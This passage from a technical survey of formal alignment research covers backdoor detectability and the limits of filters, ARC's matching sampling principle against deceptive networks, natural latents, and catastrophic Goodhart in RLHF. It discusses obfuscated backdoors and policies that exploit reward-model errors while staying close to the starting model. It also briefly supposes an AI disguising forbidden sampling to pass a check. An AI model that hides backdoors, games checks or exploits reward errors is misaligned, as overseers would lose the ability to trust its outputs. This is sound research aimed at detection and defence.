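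A defender can sometimes cope with a chosen trigger if the goal is less ambitious. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the input but not the distribution or the correct labels. Their defender only has to produce labels that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. It doesn't have to detect anything or recover the original model's output. They proved this is possible when the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. The defender queries the model on inputs that are related to the suspect one but individually look like ordinary data, so the attacker cannot have corrupted many of them without making the model visibly inaccurate.

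| Defender's power | Source of the trigger | Model class | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Random | Any class of VC dimension d | Detectable if ε is far below 1/d, and not otherwise |
| Unlimited | Attacker, before choosing f | Functions with a single 1 | Undetectable |
| Polynomial time | Random | Efficiently learnable classes | Detectable if ε is small enough |
| Polynomial time | Random | Polynomial-size circuits | Undetectable if one-way functions and obfuscators exist |
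| About one run of the model | Random, with all inputs equally likely | Polynomial-size decision trees | Detectable if ε is small enough |
| Polynomial time, but no suspect input | Attacker | Networks trained with random Fourier features | Undetectable if lattice problems are hard |
| Polynomial time, queries only | Attacker | Models of nearly linear or polynomial data | Removable without detection |

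### Is polynomial time the right bar?

Polynomial time is a suitable efficiency requirement for the impossibility theorem for circuits, because the theorem rules out defences whose running time grows as any fixed power of n, including every defence whose running time grows slowly enough to be practical. A positive result is less informative, because a polynomial-time defence may still be far too slow to use.

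In the relearning defence, for example, the defender in the proof learns 922 new functions to reach 99% confidence. For a large language model, this could mean 922 training runs. The defender could reuse the new models later, but would still have to run all 922 on each new input. The number comes from a convenient proof and is probably much larger than necessary, but even one retraining would be too expensive for most defenders.

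Christiano and colleagues describe an alternative that compares the suspect output with that of a single function, drawn at random from those close to the one supplied. Its guarantee is only slightly weaker, and they hope that small random changes to a model's parameters could approximate this method without retraining. More generally, ARC argues that defences requiring a lot of computation are worth studying because they may have approximations that require little and work well in practice.

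One could instead demand constant overhead, so that checking an input takes at most C times as long as running the model on it, for some fixed C. The decision-tree defence meets this standard, but the defence in the proof that learnable classes are defendable does not. Learning a class of VC dimension d can require a number of examples proportional to d, and the defender has to run the model to label each one. For a network with a billion parameters, that could mean roughly a billion runs to check one input. Learning often needs far fewer examples in practice than the theory suggests, but this defence would meet the standard only if it needed very few.

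A linear-time requirement would let the defender read the whole model once. For an ordinary dense network, this is nearly the same as constant overhead, since running the network uses every weight. For a decision tree, it allows much more time than constant overhead would, because a single run follows only one path through the tree.

Either definition would have to specify whether the defender may prepare before the input arrives. In the game, the function and the input arrive together and there is only one time limit. A company could run a long computation once, before releasing a model, and then check each of billions of inputs quickly. It would make sense to limit the time for preparation and the time for each check separately, and a theorem about one need not hold for the other.

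Requiring only polynomial time also ignores differences between the defender's resources and those of the model or the attacker. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They argue that a filter must use less compute than the model to be worth having, since otherwise that compute could be used to replace the model. Their theorem doesn't rule out a filter that takes twice as long as the model, but by their argument such a filter wouldn't be useful. The model and both kinds of filter may all run in polynomial time, so that requirement alone doesn't distinguish them.

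Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, studied inputs designed to make a model err and found results that depend on a quadratic gap between the attacker's and defender's resources, such as a trillion steps against a million. For every learnable classification task, either some attack fools every defender that has less than roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, or some defence withstands every attacker that has less than roughly the square root of the defender's. For tasks with many valid answers, this can fail when the gap is slightly smaller than quadratic. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also constructed tasks where a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model trained on the same budget. This is another reason to count computation done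 before the input arrives separately from computation done after.

Stricter standards have drawbacks too. Whether a program runs in linear time can depend on details such as how the machine reads its memory, whereas a program that runs in polynomial time on one ordinary kind of computer does so on the others. Constant overhead also means little without a specified constant. A company might accept a check that doubles the computation for every answer but not one that multiplies it by 1,000, and a theorem that guarantees only constant overhead allows both.

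## Advice, loopholes and an undefined word: the matching sampling principle

A time limit can also be based on how long another method takes. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle (MSP) allows an estimator about as much time as random sampling would need to reach the same accuracy. Neyman and colleagues published it in November 2025, together with a failed first draft and several variants.

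Rare failures motivate the matching sampling principle. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector, a program that outputs 1 if a model's response is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They could look for kinds of input that make a catastrophe likely and train the model to behave well on them. To do this, they need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is on each kind of input, and the obvious method is to run the model on many random examples. But if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million, it happens about once in 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each with about a million runs and multiply the results.

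Such tiny probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when the inputs change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers, but a capable model would probably detect inconsistencies. If the testers randomised details they were unsure of, such as the president's name, a few fakes might be convincing by luck, but too few to find by sampling. An estimator that examined the model's internals might find three neurons that each check one detail, and work out that the model behaves badly when all three fire, without anyone having to produce an input that fires them all.

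### The first draft and its loophole

An architecture M is the layout of a network without its parameters θ. Together they define a function M_θ, which maps n-bit inputs to numbers and may include the catastrophe detector. The estimator G takes θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, and estimates the average of M_θ over random inputs.

The first draft claims that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every ε above zero:

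1. G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
2. The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ's output.
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N, so 1/ε² runs reduce that error to ε² times the variance. For ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs. If the output is 1 for about half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, the typical error is then half a percentage point.

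The explanation π is meant for an algorithm, and people may find it as hard to understand as the network itself. Neyman and colleagues think π doesn't need to be much longer than θ, because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more structure than its size.

To see why the claim might be true, take a circuit with 100 input bits. Suppose a simple calculation that treats all the gates as independent predicts that the circuit outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. For an estimator to do as well, π has to provide the information that the simple calculation left out.

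One possibility is that different gates share inputs. The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 on an eighth of its inputs, but treating the two brackets as independent gives a sixteenth, because x₂ appears in both. The explanation could list these shared inputs. Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and that the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. Nothing explains the 49%, so π only needs to record which bits matter. G can then run the circuit on all 1,024 settings.

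The second case also shows why the principle is limited to matching sampling. If ε allows 512 runs, G can check half the settings and count the rest as 50/50. Its expected squared error is then a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. Neyman and colleagues expect a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

The draft has a loophole because π can contain the answer. If M_θ takes 100-bit inputs and outputs 0 or 1, its average is a whole number divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so π can store it exactly in 101 bits and G can copy it out. Without a definition of "mechanistic", nobody can check whether the third condition forbids this.

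Neyman and colleagues closed the loophole by giving M_θ a second input, the context c. Somebody first fixes π, then draws c at random, and G has to estimate the average over x for that particular c. The second condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

where E and Var stand for the average and the variance over the variable in the subscript. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages that G might have to estimate, and π is far too short to list them. The idea is that an estimator with a real explanation of a network should be able to answer many questions about it.

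G has to be accurate only on average over c. Accuracy for every c would be too strong a condition, because c could be a program that M_θ runs on x. Since π cannot depend on c, G would have to estimate the behaviour of the worst possible program without any advice about it.

This is ARC's main version of the principle. The first draft is the special case where c is empty, so the repair made the claim stronger. The loophole still makes that case easy but no longer makes the whole statement easy.

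### Which version implies which

Neyman and colleagues also discuss four variants.

| Variant | What changes | Relation to the main version |
|---|---|---|
| Train and explain | An algorithm has to produce the advice alongside training | Implies it |
| Average case | There are no parameters and no advice, only a random context | Follows from it |
| No ε | The estimator gets the time of a single run | Follows from it and almost implies it |
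| Verifiable advice | The estimator has to check the advice but gets more time | Stricter about advice, more lenient about time |

The main version lets each architecture have its own estimator. Neyman and colleagues show that requiring a single estimator for all architectures would not make the claim stronger. One architecture treats θ as a program and runs it for up to a million steps. Any other architecture that finishes within that limit can be rewritten as such a program, which adds only a fixed amount to the length of θ. An estimator for this architecture would therefore work for all the others.

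**Train and explain.** In the main version, a good explanation only has to exist, which is little use to a developer who cannot find it. In this variant, a training algorithm T turns random bits s into parameters θ. The bits determine the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Every T must have an explaining algorithm E that turns the same bits into π and takes at most a constant times as long as T. The error is now averaged over s as well as c.

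This variant implies the main version, because T could be an algorithm that always outputs one particular θ, and E would then have to output a suitable π for it. The reverse does not follow, since a network might have an explanation that takes far longer to find than the network took to train.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, now ARC's executive director, assesses these separately. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His main reason for optimism is that mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds much more complex behaviour, and he hopes it could also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. The analogy may be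 weak, because mathematicians often partly understand a phenomenon by the time they notice it, whereas gradient descent selects behaviour only for lowering the loss.

The explaining algorithm E receives the training algorithm T's random bits because the finished parameters may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that the obfuscators described in the previous section exist, and these can hide how a program works from any efficient observer. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center concludes that if somebody obfuscated a network's weights, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. But with the random bits, E can repeat every step of training. If T first built a readable program and then scrambled it, E could base π on the readable version.

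ARC therefore plans to watch training and add whatever the model learns to the advice. Winer's examples of such knowledge include a chemical that improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer, and a rule of thumb for playing Go. If a model's harmful plan relied on a scientific fact that no human knew, the advice would contain that fact, and the estimated probability of catastrophe should reflect it.

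The order of quantifiers leaves a gap, because E may depend on T. Suppose a company starts from a downloaded model in which somebody has used a secret key to hide a backdoor. The principle could still be true, because some explaining algorithm has that key built in, but the company would have no way to write that algorithm. Watching training only helps with structure that forms during the training being watched, and this backdoor was there before the company started.

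If finding the explanation takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which Neyman and colleagues consider a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe. But the time limit, like constant overhead, doesn't specify the size of the constant.

If θ is empty, π must be empty too, and the context c can be a whole network or program. The claim is then that some mechanistic estimator matches sampling on average over random choices of c. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) proves a result of this kind for wide random networks.

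For programs in general, the average-case claim is stronger than it looks. If c has 20 bits, there are about a million possible programs, so the squared error on any one of them is at most about a million times the average. So as ε shrinks, the estimator has to approach the right answer for every program, however complex. Since it gets no advice, it would probably have to search for structure on its own.

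The average case does not imply the main version, but Neyman and colleagues suggest a possible way to get from one to the other. The advice could be a compressed form of θ, meaning a shorter program that quickly rebuilds it. They hope any structure that would mislead an estimator also makes θ compressible. If so, a program that nobody could compress further should behave like a random one, and an average-case estimator could handle it.

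One difficulty is that a short program and a random seed are enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data, but only by repeating the whole training process. Winer suggests that the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. He admits that these ideas are half-baked and that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

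This variant removes ε by fixing it at 1. The estimator may take about as long as one run of M, and its squared error may be as large as the variance of one output. The case ε = 0.01 can be recovered with a new architecture M′ that runs M on 10,000 inputs and outputs the average. The variance of its output is 10,000 times smaller, and one run of M′ takes as long as 10,000 runs of M. An estimator that matches one run of M′ therefore matches 10,000 samples of M.

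This is slightly weaker than the main version because it might require a different estimator and explanation for each number of inputs. The main version requires the same estimator and explanation to work for every ε.

In the same construction, M′ could be any sophisticated sampling program that is right on average, with its coin tosses as the input. So matching plain sampling on every architecture comes close to matching every sampling method on every architecture. Hilton confirms that the strongest forms of the principle require this. ARC has not achieved it for trained networks. In its experiments on small transformers, sophisticated sampling methods beat the best method that used the model's internals.

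In the no-coincidence conjecture, the verifier has to reject all advice for 99% of random circuits. The MSP has no such requirement, so G can trust the advice π without checking it. Neyman and colleagues defend this by pointing to the case of a θ that someone chose because it was unlucky.

Suppose θ has 100 bits and each value gives a different random function from 30-bit inputs to 0 or 1. Among these 2¹⁰⁰ functions, the one that outputs 1 most often does so on about 50.02% of its inputs. No structure explains this excess. If π could contain only the statement that the function looks random, G would estimate 50%, and sampling would become more accurate than G after about 8 million runs. With a hundred times as much time, G could run the function on most of the roughly one billion possible inputs and largely correct the error.

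The verifiable version therefore multiplies G's allowed running time by the length of θ. For a network with a billion parameters, that factor is at least a billion, which Neyman and colleagues doubt is feasible. They prefer to let π contain the unverified statement that θ is unlucky. In the train-and-explain variant, E could detect this by observing T's search for an unlucky θ. The accuracy condition already guarantees good estimates on average over training runs.

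### A rule instead of a definition

The random context stops G from copying the answer, but G could still sample. Only the third condition, that G be "mechanistic", keeps the principle from being trivially true. Without it, G could ignore π, run M_θ on 1/ε² random values of x, and report the average. Forbidding G to use randomness would not help much, because π could contain a short seed that generates the sample inputs. Averaged over all seeds, the error would be the same as for random sampling, so for any given ε at least one seed does no worse.

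Neyman and colleagues say that mechanistic estimation is deductive, working from the network's structure, while sampling is inductive. Sampling can show that there is a reason for a high average without showing what it is. Winer gives ARC's usual working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The rule applies to the whole network, to single neurons, and to any complicated object that the estimator builds from the network. Otherwise an estimator could sample a neuron or one of these objects instead of the whole network.

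Winer gives the example of estimating how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats (so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and let S be the average of λ(i) over all i up to 2³⁰.

Suppose someone checks 100 random numbers and finds that 60 have an even number of factors and 40 an odd number. Sampling gives S = 20/100 = 0.2. A mechanistic estimator can start from the assumptions that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values for different numbers are uncorrelated. Its initial estimate is zero, and each number it checks changes the estimate only by that number's own share of the total. After the same 100 checks, it gives

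S = 20/2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000002.

Both methods chose the numbers at random, which the rule allows, but only the sampler relied on the assumption that the other billion numbers resemble the 100 it had checked.

Here the mechanistic estimate is much better. If the values behave like independent coin tosses, S is typically about 1/33,000, and sampling would need about a billion checks to be that accurate. Mathematicians proved long ago that the two values balance out in the long run. Winer wrote in June 2026 that the independence assumption was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly speaking, the hypothesis implies only that, over long ranges, the total is not much larger than independence would suggest, which is weaker than full independence but is what this estimate needs.

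The same method could fail badly on a function that was always +1 for some complicated reason. After 100 checks, the mechanistic estimate would still be close to zero, while sampling would give the correct answer, 1. ARC claims that in every such case somebody could supply an argument, as advice, that corrects the estimate. This belief also underlies the no-coincidence conjecture.

The rule is meant to help with deceptive alignment. A network might deceive through the way its neurons interact, even though no single neuron can. Winer therefore wants estimators to break a network into pieces that are simple and cannot "conspire". Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms they treat as uncorrelated.

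### The earlier search for axioms

Before the MSP, ARC tried to list the properties that any reasonable estimator should have. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and outputs G(Y | Π), its best guess at Y based on those arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Without any arguments, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90, because the average digit is 4.5. Given a proof that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate should rise to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Given proofs for all twenty digits, it should be 78, the true sum.

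Two of the proposed axioms are linearity and respect for proofs. Linearity requires the estimate of aX + bY to be a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. Respect for proofs requires that, if Y is provably at least zero, a suitable argument keeps the estimate of Y from falling below zero. Neyman found an algorithm that satisfies both axioms for circuits by listing all the constraints they impose and solving them together. But its estimates change when somebody adds an uninformative argument, so an estimator can satisfy both axioms and still be unreasonable.

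Christiano and colleagues looked for a third axiom in the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version, iterated estimation, says that if Π′ is part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example, an estimator that has not yet received the proof about √101 should expect its later estimate to be 90, the same as its current one. But a programmer could satisfy this axiom by making the estimator recognise expressions of this form and output the required number, while still estimating all other expressions as badly as before. The axiom is also hard to use, because even its simplest consequences involve the estimator's own code.

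Christiano and colleagues then tried a property called accuracy, which avoids the self-reference. It requires the estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors over a specified distribution of expressions. They tested it on two problems, the first of which was to estimate the average product of several correlated, normally distributed random variables. For this problem, they proved that combining two simple estimates into an accurate weighted sum is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic problem, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

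The second problem was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products. One combination of three simple estimates is accurate, but it sometimes gives a negative answer for a table with no negative entries, such as a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and eight 0s, whose permanent is 0. A more natural combination gives 0 for that table but is not accurate in general.

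They also thought the choice of distribution was arbitrary. They concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute for the original idea. They had no other axiom to propose, but found it plausible that one exists.

The MSP avoids some of these difficulties by requiring less. A heuristic estimator has to respond sensibly to any set of arguments, including a cherry-picked one that covers only the positive terms of a sum. The MSP only requires that some good explanation exists for each θ. The choice of distribution also matters less, because M can include a program that turns random bits into structured inputs, such as pictures of animals. A claim about every architecture therefore covers every distribution such a program can produce.

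### Can a statement with an undefined word guide research?

Neyman and colleagues think the MSP is formal enough to guide their own work, because ARC's researchers have strong opinions about what counts as mechanistic. Hilton says very few edge cases are left, though ARC cannot yet state the definition in a way that others can check. A definition would make ARC's work much easier, but Hilton thinks the project might succeed without one.

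Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a related term, mechanistic interpretability, as the practice of producing explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions, including being causal and falsifiable. But their definition classifies explanations, and ARC needs one that classifies estimation algorithms. ARC's explanations are strings of bits that only have to make good estimates possible.

Real data is at least one edge case for the working rule. Nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it for help with homework, so somebody has to measure that by sampling. Taken literally, the rule forbids this, because it applies to every object. Winer makes an exception for the world outside the model, arguing that training has optimised the model to look good and perhaps to fool people, while nothing has optimised nature that way. The exception is sensible, but it depends on what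 ARC wants the estimates for, and an outsider could not have worked out from the rule alone what to exempt.

The word "mechanistic" is sometimes unnecessary. Wu and colleagues, who describe their methods as "sample-free", proved two main theorems about random networks. In the first, an estimator achieves a certain error within a certain time. Ordinary sampling does too, so the theorem is interesting only because of how the estimator works. In the second, an estimator can be faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width when the required error is small enough. Readers can see the value of that speedup without deciding whether the method is mechanistic. Outsiders can also understand the goal of a contest that ARC runs with AIcrowd to improve on these algorithms without needing the word.

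Leaving "mechanistic" undefined makes the MSP harder to refute than to confirm. Researchers can confirm one case with a single estimator that everyone accepts as mechanistic, but to refute the principle they would have to show that no mechanistic estimator works, including those nobody has thought of, and that requires a definition. They cannot avoid defining the word by proving that no estimator of any kind meets the other two conditions, because sampling essentially meets them.

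Christiano nevertheless calls ARC's agenda a specific and falsifiable bet, and writes in *Returning to ARC* that if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. That is reasonable for a research programme, since ARC would have grounds to stop if it kept failing to find good estimators for trained networks. But this failure would not show whether the principle is false or the estimators are just hard to find.

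Christiano also expects AI to do more and more of ARC's technical work. An AI system told to find estimators that meet the first two conditions could start with sampling and, if told not to sample, look for forms of sampling that are harder to recognize. Until "mechanistic" is defined, ARC's researchers will have to judge each candidate themselves.

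## Error tolerances: when "approximately" changes the answer

A lottery ticket with no chance of winning is worth nothing, but one with almost no chance can be worth any amount if the prize is large enough. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion pounds is worth £1,000 on average. A tiny chance of winning therefore guarantees that the ticket is almost worthless only if the prize is limited.

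Many formal claims in alignment have conditions that real systems meet only approximately, so the claims need a measure of how close is close enough. The matching sampling principle uses squared error. Claims about probability distributions often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is the average number of extra bits it takes to record outcomes of P in a code designed for Q. It is zero when P and Q are equal, but D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence treats both distributions alike by comparing each with their average, M:

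JS(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M).

Suppose P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that rarely lands tails.

| Measure, in bits | Q lands tails 1% of the time | Q lands tails once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| D(P‖Q) | 2.33 | 8.97 |
| D(Q‖P) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| JS(P, Q) | 0.28 | 0.31 |

As the probability of tails under Q approaches zero, D(P‖Q) grows without limit, while the JS divergence never exceeds one bit. A claim can therefore be true under one measure and false under the other.

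### Natural latents

People from different cultures share many concepts, and trained networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalises part of the belief that different minds settle on the same concepts. In the paper's setup, Alice and Bob have models that make the same predictions about two observed variables, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, which nobody observes directly, but the two latents may differ. When can Alice be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses?

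The answer is that Alice's latent Λ must meet two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas, the gas's temperature is approximately a natural latent. We can work out the temperature from either part, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about one part from the other.

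Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, so it has to account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since X₁ and X₂ each determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee therefore requires X₁ to determine her latent, and the same argument applies to X₂.

This theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the redundancy error by conditional entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing one variable. If the mediation error of Bob's latent is at most a and the redundancy error of Alice's is at most b, then Bob's latent leaves at most a + 2b bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In their example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and asks whether heads or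 tails was more common in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

The theorem is narrower than the original belief. Some pairs of variables have no natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell argue only informally that minds will use natural latents where they exist. They expect systems with limited capacity to represent a natural latent because it is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the pair.

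### A proof that failed

Wentworth and Lorell also use a weaker, "stochastic" kind of natural latent. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") gave an example in which the temperature affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, checking your skin adds almost no information about the temperature, and vice versa. That is enough for stochastic redundancy, although neither observation reveals the exact temperature. A deterministic latent, the kind defined above, would be roughly whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs.

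If a stochastic natural latent meets its conditions exactly, a deterministic one always exists too. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this also holds approximately, so that if a stochastic latent has errors of at most ε, a deterministic one exists with errors of at most a small multiple of ε. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and in August they published their own.

It relied on a claim from the previous day's post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The post started with a latent Λ whose two stochastic redundancy errors, measured by KL divergence, are each at most ε. It replaced Λ with Λ′, sampled from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Λ′ is then independent of X₁ given X₂, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The post claimed that the error on the other is at most 9ε.

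The proof had three steps. The first replaced Λ with a variable that usually shows a blank and occasionally shows Λ. This shrinks all the errors in proportion, so it would be enough to prove the claim for tiny errors. The second step treated KL divergence, for tiny errors, as a squared distance in ordinary geometry. The third added up three short distances to get the factor of 3² = 9.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the second step was invalid. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance only when the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is close to 1, and the first step does not change that ratio. It might turn probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.0002 and 0.0001, which are much closer together but still differ by a factor of two. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen and Harwood gave a counterexample in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10. Both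 they and the post's writers, John Wentworth and David Lorell, had seen similar results earlier and taken them for numerical errors. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood then found that the error could grow by an arbitrarily large factor, so the claim would still be false if 9 were replaced with a larger number.

A fire alarm gives a simpler counterexample. Let Λ be whether a building has a fire on a given day, and suppose a fire has probability t. A camera, X₁, always shows whether there is a fire. An alarm, X₂, rings for every fire but gives false alarms as often as real ones, so it rings with probability 2t. The camera leaves no uncertainty about Λ, and the alarm leaves one bit on the days when it rings, so the larger redundancy error is 2t bits.

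Resampling here means tossing a coin whenever the alarm rings and declaring a "fire" if it lands heads. On days when the camera shows no fire, the probability of a declared fire is about t/2, but it rises to 1/2 if the alarm rings. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, which grows without limit as t shrinks. The new error is 2.6 times the old one if t is one in a thousand, 5.1 times if t is one in a million, and 10.1 times if t is one in a trillion. The post assumed that every combination of values is possible, but adding camera and alarm faults far rarer than fires would barely change these factors. Under JS divergence, the new error is about 0.9 times the old one for every small t.

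The alarm example refutes only the resampling claim. The original latent, whether there is a fire, is already a good deterministic latent, so the conjecture holds in this case.

### The conjecture since then

At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the resampling claim under JS divergence. It covers mediation as well as redundancy, and each new error is at most five times the sum of the three original errors. The geometric argument works this time because the square root of the JS divergence is a true distance, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Lorell was not sure that JS was the right measure for the rest of the theory.

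A bound also holds under KL divergence if we resample the latent from one variable, then resample the result from the other. The KL divergence of the original distribution from the final one is at most the sum of the two original errors. The false claim was about the divergence of the intermediate distribution from the final one, and the intermediate distribution gives more weight to events that resampling has made more common, such as declared fires.

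Neither result proved the conjecture that a deterministic latent exists. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), Harwood and Gillen reported that they still couldn't prove it but thought it was true. In the cases they searched by computer, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

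Lorell proved the conjecture under KL divergence in August 2026, making heavy use of AI models, and the Lean program checked the proof. For any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. So the first proof's conclusion was correct, even though one of its steps was false. Other contributors have since lowered the constant to 96, and one has shown that it cannot be below 1.948.

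The size of the constant determines whether the theorem is informative. A latent that always takes the same value satisfies redundancy perfectly, and if X₁ and X₂ are each a single bit, its mediation error is at most one bit. With a constant of 1,771, the theorem therefore improves on this trivial latent only if the stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.0006 bits. With a constant of 96, the threshold is about 0.01 bits.

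It also matters that the theorem adds the errors together. The conjecture would be false if it further required the deterministic latent's mediation error to be no larger than the stochastic one's. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. A stochastic latent that reveals X₁ 1% of the time, and is otherwise blank, has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a total redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is slightly too large to meet the new requirement. Every non-constant function of X₁ and X₂ has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, about 100 times the stochastic latent's, and this factor grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals X₁ less often.

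### Staying close to the starting model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to predict how people would rate an output, and training then adjusts the language model to score highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. Training then tries to maximise

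E[U] − β·D(π‖π₀),

where U is the predicted reward, π is the new policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model that stays close to its starting point cannot exploit the reward model's mistakes.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this depends on how common extreme errors are. The paper writes U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x. For example, a tail of 1/x³ is heavy, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

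If the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any target and any tolerance, however small, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence below the tolerance. Suppose the error in the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. Errors above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and average 1.5 million. A policy that produces such outputs once in 150,000 times raises the average reward by 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 bits. Using rarer outputs with larger errors would give the same increase with an even smaller KL divergence. If the error instead exceeded x with probability e⁻ˣ, raising its average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least about 11 bits.

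If V is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence keeps its average close to the starting model's. The policy therefore gets an enormous reward but is no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The failure would also be hard to notice because, as *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out, such a policy behaves like the starting model almost all the time.

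With light tails, the result can be the opposite. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average of V grow without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true value. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes large normally distributed errors on outputs with V between −1 and 1 but none on the rest. Nearly all outputs with an extremely high reward are then mediocre ones with lucky errors, so their average value never gets far above 1. (Kwa and colleagues say that it tends to 0, but it should tend to 1. Either way, it does not grow without limit.)

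The heavy-tail theorem shows that a bad policy exists but, like the definition of hackability, doesn't address whether training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to lead to a policy far from the starting model, which might be useful. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence to a fixed target.

Taken literally, the theorem never applies to a real language model. A model with a limited context has finitely many possible outputs, so its reward has a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed. The practical question is whether the rewards look heavy-tailed up to sufficiently large values.

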